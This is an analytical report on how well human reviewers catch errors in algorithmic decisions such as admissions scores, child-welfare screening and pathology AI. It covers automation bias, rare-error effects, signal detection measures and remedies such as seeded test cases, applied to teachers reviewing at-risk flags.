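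The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%). For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues found no clear effect among the highest-scoring applicants either.

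The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an effect at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 points, would raise a typical applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The experiment can't exclude an effect of that size, which would matter to applicants.

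The result also doesn't show that the officers corrected bad scores. They would have produced the same result by ignoring the score or by giving it some weight but discounting small differences between scores. The university offered the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led automatically to a decision. Officers had recommendation letters and school reports that the models lacked.

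Lee and colleagues describe other studies of real decisions that also found professionals don't simply follow a score. In Virginia, risk scores influenced the length of judges' sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

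### Does extra information explain the difference?

One possible explanation is that reviewers help most when they have information the model lacks and that information lets them see the error, as with the teacher who knew about her student's operation.

| Study | Did reviewers have extra information? | Could they see the error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Yes, the call and the correct records | Often | Caught many scores that were too low |
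| Woo and colleagues | Probably, proof of income or employment | Sometimes | Rate changes predicted default |
| Edakoth and colleagues | No, the same photographs | Usually, but less at strict settings | Rejected most false matches and a third of true ones |
| Sele and Chugunova | No, the same nine facts | Rarely | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, when they saw the clinical history | Sometimes | History helped, but AI did not on average |

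The child-welfare and maths-score studies fit the explanation best. Allegheny's workers could check the family's history, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had no other information to compare with the recommendation. The LendingClub study fits if proof of income or employment explains the reviewers' results, but not if Woo and colleagues are right that the reviewers only used the same facts differently.

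The face-recognition study is an exception, because volunteers caught most false matches without extra information. People and software compare faces differently, so judging the same evidence in a different way can apparently partly substitute for new evidence. The study does support the point that more visible errors are easier to catch, since volunteers caught fewer errors as the faces became more alike.

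Even when both conditions hold, reviewers may not correct the error. The Greek teachers could see from a checklist which answers were right but still left much of the error uncorrected. The radiologists had useful information of their own but combined it badly with the AI's. Allegheny's workers had the same records whether a score was too high or too low, yet mainly caught the scores that were too low. The explanation also leaves out what reviewers want, which seems to have mattered in the welfare experiments.

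A reviewer's discretion can make decisions fairer or less fair. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found Allegheny's call workers narrowed the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. They also cite a study that found Kentucky judges overrode a recommended default in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Both groups of officials could consider things outside the score.

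Only the radiology experiment randomly varied the extra information. The other studies differ in their tasks, reviewers and stakes, and any of these differences could explain the results. The evidence is therefore more useful for identifying where review might work than for predicting that it will. A reviewer who has only the model's inputs and no better way to interpret them is unlikely to improve on a good model.

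### How similar are these reviewers to teachers?

The closest educational parallel is a student-advising programme at Georgia State University. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial there in which about two-thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context outside the algorithm. This suggests that staff in education have relevant information of their own, but it doesn't show how often the advisers used it to correct a wrong prediction.

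Many teachers know more about their students than the reviewers in these studies knew about the people whose cases they reviewed. This could change what happens when a school raises its threshold. In face recognition, the false matches that survive a strict setting are hard for people to catch because they are looking at the same faces as the software. A teacher may easily recognise that an at-risk flag with a score of 0.95 is wrong if she knows that the student was in hospital. But this advantage disappears if the school sends the flag to someone who doesn't know the student, and it is weaker if the student is new or the teacher has several hundred students.

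Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on its type. In Allegheny, the correct record existed and a worker could find it, as when a school office has miscoded an absence. But many wrong at-risk flags are mistaken predictions based on accurate records. No file contains the correct answer in those cases, so the teacher has to make her own prediction.

Teachers also work under different conditions. Allegheny's call workers screened reports as their job, had done so without the score, and needed a supervisor's approval to close reports with the highest-risk label. A teacher may review flags between lessons, and if she started teaching after the school adopted the system, she may never have judged students' risk without it. She will probably also have to confirm or reject a label, whereas the admissions officers saw the score as one item in a large application.

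## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what raises the catch rate?

Reviewers miss errors because seeing the model's answer biases their judgement towards it, because they stop expecting rare errors, and because accepting an answer takes less work than changing it. Many errors are also hard to see. Several remedies raise the catch rate, but some do so only by making reviewers override more decisions overall, including correct ones.

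### Catching more errors or just overriding more

Signal detection theory can tell these effects apart. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The theory treats each decision as leaving the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong decisions raise more doubt on average than right ones, but there is overlap, and the reviewer overrides whenever her doubt passes a certain level. That level is her criterion. Her discrimination, written *d′*, is the gap between her average doubt about wrong decisions and her average doubt about right ones, in standard deviations. If doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then

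*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

A teacher who catches 60% of wrong flags and overturns 10% of right ones has a *d′* of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. If she becomes more sceptical and catches 80% of wrong flags with the same *d′*, she also overturns about 24% of right ones. The table applies both sets of rates to 150 flags, of which 75 are wrong, and adds a teacher who is better at telling wrong flags from right ones.

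| | *d′* | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Wrong flags removed | Right flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 1.53 | 60% | 10% | 45 | 7 or 8 |
| Same discrimination, more sceptical | 1.53 | 80% | 24% | 60 | 18 |
| Better discrimination | 2.12 | 80% | 10% | 60 | 7 or 8 |

Scepticism helps slightly here, because it removes 15 more wrong flags and only about 11 more correct ones. If only 15 of the 150 flags were wrong, the same change would remove three more wrong flags and about 19 more correct ones.

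A difference in catch rates can therefore be misleading. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, tutors who saw only the AI's verdict caught more of its errors than non-tutors did, but they also overturned more of its correct verdicts. *d′* works out to about 0.4 for both groups, so the tutors were more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at telling its errors from its correct verdicts.

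### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring pulls reviewers toward an answer they have already seen, whatever its source, while automation bias depends on the answer coming from a machine. Researchers can separate the two by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources, as Goulas and colleagues did with the Greek teachers. The algorithm label accounted for only a small part of the error the teachers left uncorrected. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave physicians human-written advice but labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under either label.

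Automated suggestions can strongly influence even experts. The same paper summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms while seeing an AI's suggested ratings, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between right and wrong suggestions must partly come from the right ones helping, so it overstates the harm from the wrong ones.

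To measure how much automation bias lowers the catch rate, researchers need to know what each reviewer would have decided without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, a catch rate of 22%, and gave the model's wrong answer in 93. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so most of the missed errors were on cases that the pathologists found hard anyway. In the other 12, the pathologist had abandoned a right diagnosis. Preventing all 12 of those changes would have raised the catch rate only to 32%.

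Other studies also find that automation bias is real but not dominant. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the rate of errors that pathologists probably would not have made without the AI was about 7%. The pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

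Studies of automation bias probably disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the evidence of bias was weaker or absent. Teachers reviewing their own students resemble the experts more than the crowd workers, though the mammography results show that experience does not always prevent automation bias.

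### Errors that reviewers stop expecting

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which reducing the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people see rare targets less well or are only less willing to report them. Each comparison was between searches in which the target was present about half the time and searches in which it was much rarer, typically present 2% to 5% of the time. When targets were rare, participants' criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell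 whether a target was present did not measurably change. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

Reviewers can be paying full attention and still use a stricter criterion. If only 5% of the flags she sees are wrong, the teacher with a *d′* of 1.53 would get the most labels right by catching about 12% of the wrong flags and overturning about 0.4% of the right ones. A school that judges reviewers by their overall accuracy therefore encourages them to let rare errors through. If a wrong flag does much more harm than a wrongful override, the school has to tell reviewers so.

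The effect may be weaker in schools, or even reverse, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes start counting borderline examples when clear ones become scarce. Reviewing flags is closer to classification than to searching a suitcase, and teachers seldom learn whether they were right. As a model improves and wrong flags become rarer, some teachers might therefore start overturning correct ones. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the share of wrong flags teachers see.

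### Time pressure

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether a heavier workload makes reviewers accept more algorithmic decisions, as one would expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested this by putting pathologists under time pressure. They did not show automation bias more often, but their estimates moved closer to the AI's wrong ones, so their errors may have been larger. Automation bias occurred in few cases, so the study could have missed a change in its frequency.

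*What's the Difference?* (2026) found that time pressure even reduced a related error in pathology called "false confirmation", in which an AI's estimate happens to match the pathologist's own wrong estimate and makes the pathologist less likely to abandon it. These experiments limited the time for each case. They didn't test people in the position of a teacher with 40 flags to clear at the end of a day, when fatigue and boredom may matter more than the time limit.

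### The effort of correcting: an experiment with emissions tables

Accepting a label usually takes one click, while changing it may require a new score, a reason or a form. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of that extra work on 2,784 online participants in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure attributed to an AI, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on such tables.

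They varied three things independently:

- Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to reject it.
- The AI's figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had also answered a survey on their attitudes to AI.

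| | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to enter the correct value | Lower | Lower | 68%, compared with 66% |
| First three figures wrong instead of right | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chance of a bonus | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| More favourable attitude to AI | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Beck and colleagues emphasize in their published abstract that participants accepted more wrong figures when they had the extra step of finding the correct value. The fuller results in the preprint are less discouraging, because participants also rejected fewer right figures and were slightly more accurate overall. Since there were four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy could rise only if the percentage of right figures rejected fell by over a third more than the percentage of wrong figures caught. The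 extra step may have stopped some people from rejecting figures on a vague suspicion. The gain in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took, so the safest interpretation is that the step made people less willing to reject figures but did little to help them tell right figures from wrong ones.

The early figures had no lasting influence, which is mildly reassuring for a school whose system performs well or badly at first. But three tables give reviewers much less exposure than a term of using the same software.

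Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't mean that schools should choose sceptics as reviewers. More than half the scored figures were wrong, so a general readiness to reject improved accuracy, but it could easily reduce accuracy with a model that is right nine times in ten. Participants also already held these attitudes, so whatever made them sceptical may have made them careful too.

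The type of error affected the catch rate far more than any change the researchers made to the task. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. A teacher checking a flag against a register is looking for the easier kind of error, while judging whether a pattern of logins means trouble is closer to the cases that required technical knowledge.

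### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer who decides before she sees the model's answer can't anchor on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 people, participants accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. A school that added such a step could therefore expect complaints, and the teachers who need it most may benefit less.

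The drawback of recording a judgement first is that reviewers cling to it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's advice, they rejected the advice 80% of the time if it was wrong but adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right. Recording a judgement first therefore suits a school that mainly wants to catch errors and whose teachers judge well unaided.

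### Hiding the answer and adding a second reader

Berger and colleagues used the same data to test a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. One person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When the people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, the chance of a right result is

*p*<sub>H</sub>*p*<sub>AI</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>²(1 − *p*<sub>AI</sub>) + *p*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>)*p*<sub>AI</sub>

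where *p*<sub>H</sub> is each person's accuracy and *p*<sub>AI</sub> the AI's. The terms cover agreement on the right answer, a right first person whom the second one backs, and a right AI whom the second person backs. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the result is right 82.6% of the time.

The procedure's actual accuracy gain over showing people the AI's advice averaged 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27) and was positive in all ten datasets. But the procedure catches fewer of the AI's errors. Compared with showing the advice, it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

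| | AI's answer shown as advice | AI's answer hidden, second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final decision agrees with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final decision rejects it | 80% | 47% |

The second person did poorly when the AI was wrong because those cases tended to be hard for people too. But the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. By these figures, the losses would outweigh the gains if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time, so the procedure would not help the hypothetical district, where half the flags are wrong.

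A second reader also has to be good at the task. The least accurate third of participants gained 17 points over AI advice when the second person came from the most accurate third, and lost a point when the second person came from the least accurate third. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, which people did with only 51% accuracy unaided, the procedure did worse than AI advice with an explanation. Most teachers are close to chance at recognising AI-written essays, so asking a second teacher would add little. The amount of extra work also varies, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues combined judgements that people had already made on their own, and did not test the procedure with people who knew they were part of it.

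Texas uses another form of hiding, in which the human scorer's mark replaces the engine's. A less drastic option is to hide only the predictions most likely to be wrong and leave those cases to the reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study of this approach, in which clinicians saw either all of a model's predictions or only some. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones but increased false negatives. For a list of at-risk students, that could mean fewer are wrongly flagged but more are missed.

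### Explanations and training

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch errors. In the tutor experiment, written reasons made people accept more of the AI's verdicts, whether they were right or wrong. Four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed included explanations, and in the one with expert dermatologists, the dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. An explanation may still help if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the date of the attendance data.

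The evidence on training is thin. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the benefits of training reviewers and of showing them confidence scores appear inconsistent. The title of a preprint by Puppart and Aru, listed in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, states that a short AI-literacy lesson does not reduce over-reliance. Awareness of automation bias, the remedy that the EU AI Act prescribes, might only make reviewers more suspicious in general, so that they reject more decisions without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Training in the subject matter seems more promising, because many of the rule-based errors in the emissions tables got past people who did not know the rules, but Beck and colleagues did not test it.

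### Bonuses and accountability

Beck's bonus may have failed because it was small and only one participant in ten could win it, or because participants were already trying hard. In the welfare experiments, rewards for accuracy did reduce reviewers' errors, though reviewers still did worse than the algorithm. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that in one experiment a financial stake made people more accurate, but only when they had AI advice. In another, people with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often and declined to answer more often. An "I can't tell" option might therefore help reviewers, although, as the title indicates, AI advice makes people less willing to use one.

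In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A school could apply this by giving reviewers more credit for catching an error than for confirming a label, though this might encourage needless overrides.

The effect of accountability is harder to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but a bonus is not the same as having to defend a decision to a parent. The nearest measured equivalent is being observed. In a study cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), filming people as they searched improved their detection in general but did not reduce the extra misses when targets were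 rare.

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group only judge whether the AI is right and another group make the corrections. The first group would then no longer save effort by accepting an answer. This split is untested, and it might have lowered accuracy slightly in their experiment, since people who only had to reject a figure, not correct it, wrongly overrode the AI more often.

### Seeded cases

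A school can test whether any of these remedies works for its own reviewers by adding cases to the queue whose right answer it already knows. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a fake weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who detects the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

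Seeding can raise the catch rate as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on 10% of screens. They mixed 50 extra screens with a T into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share with a T to 25%, and told students where the T was after each extra screen. Students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. In a later experiment with two target letters, the share found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

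The gain depended on what the researchers seeded. When students were looking for both Ts and Os but only one of the letters appeared on the extra screens, they got no better at finding the other. A school that seeds only miscoded absences would probably teach its reviewers to look for miscoded absences. It is also uncertain whether seeding makes reviewers better at telling errors from correct decisions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback succeeded, and they also increased false alarms.

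Seeded cases should resemble real ones closely enough that reviewers can't pick them out. The school can draw them from past cases where the right answer is well established, keep the usual format and range of scores, and include hard errors about as often as they really occur. The cases should appear at random points in the queue, and someone must remove them before the school acts on the results.

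Seeding files is easy with anonymous essays but awkward with at-risk flags, because a teacher will notice a student she has never met. She also can't use what she knows about her own students, which may be her main advantage over the model. Seeded files from another school would therefore measure how well she reads records, and could understate how well she reviews flags in her own class. To check her reviews of those flags, the school might have a second person thoroughly investigate a random sample of her real decisions.

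The set of seeded flags must include right decisions as well as wrong ones. If every seeded flag were wrong, a teacher who overturned everything would score 100%, and the school couldn't calculate her wrongful override rate or her *d′*. But the mix can also change the behaviour the school wants to measure. If 50 of 1,000 real flags are wrong and the school adds 50 wrong and 50 right ones, the share of wrong flags in the queue rises from 5% to 9%, and reviewers may become more willing to override than they would be without the test.

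The school can estimate the catch rate more precisely if it seeds more wrong cases. With 50 wrong cases and a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points. Narrowing it to 10 points takes 93 wrong cases, and 5 points takes 369. If the school also seeds 50 right cases and finds a wrongful override rate of 10%, the estimate of *d′* is 1.53, but the true value could be from about 0.9 to 2.1. A reviewer at the low end can barely tell right flags from wrong ones, while one at the high end catches 80% of errors with the same wrongful override rate.

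To test a remedy, the school has to compare the catch rate before and after the change. It would need about 80 wrong cases each time to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, and far more to detect a smaller rise. At ten minutes a file, one teacher would need nearly 17 hours to review 50 wrong and 50 right cases. Most schools would have to divide the cases among many teachers, which gives a group average and may hide a reviewer who catches almost nothing.
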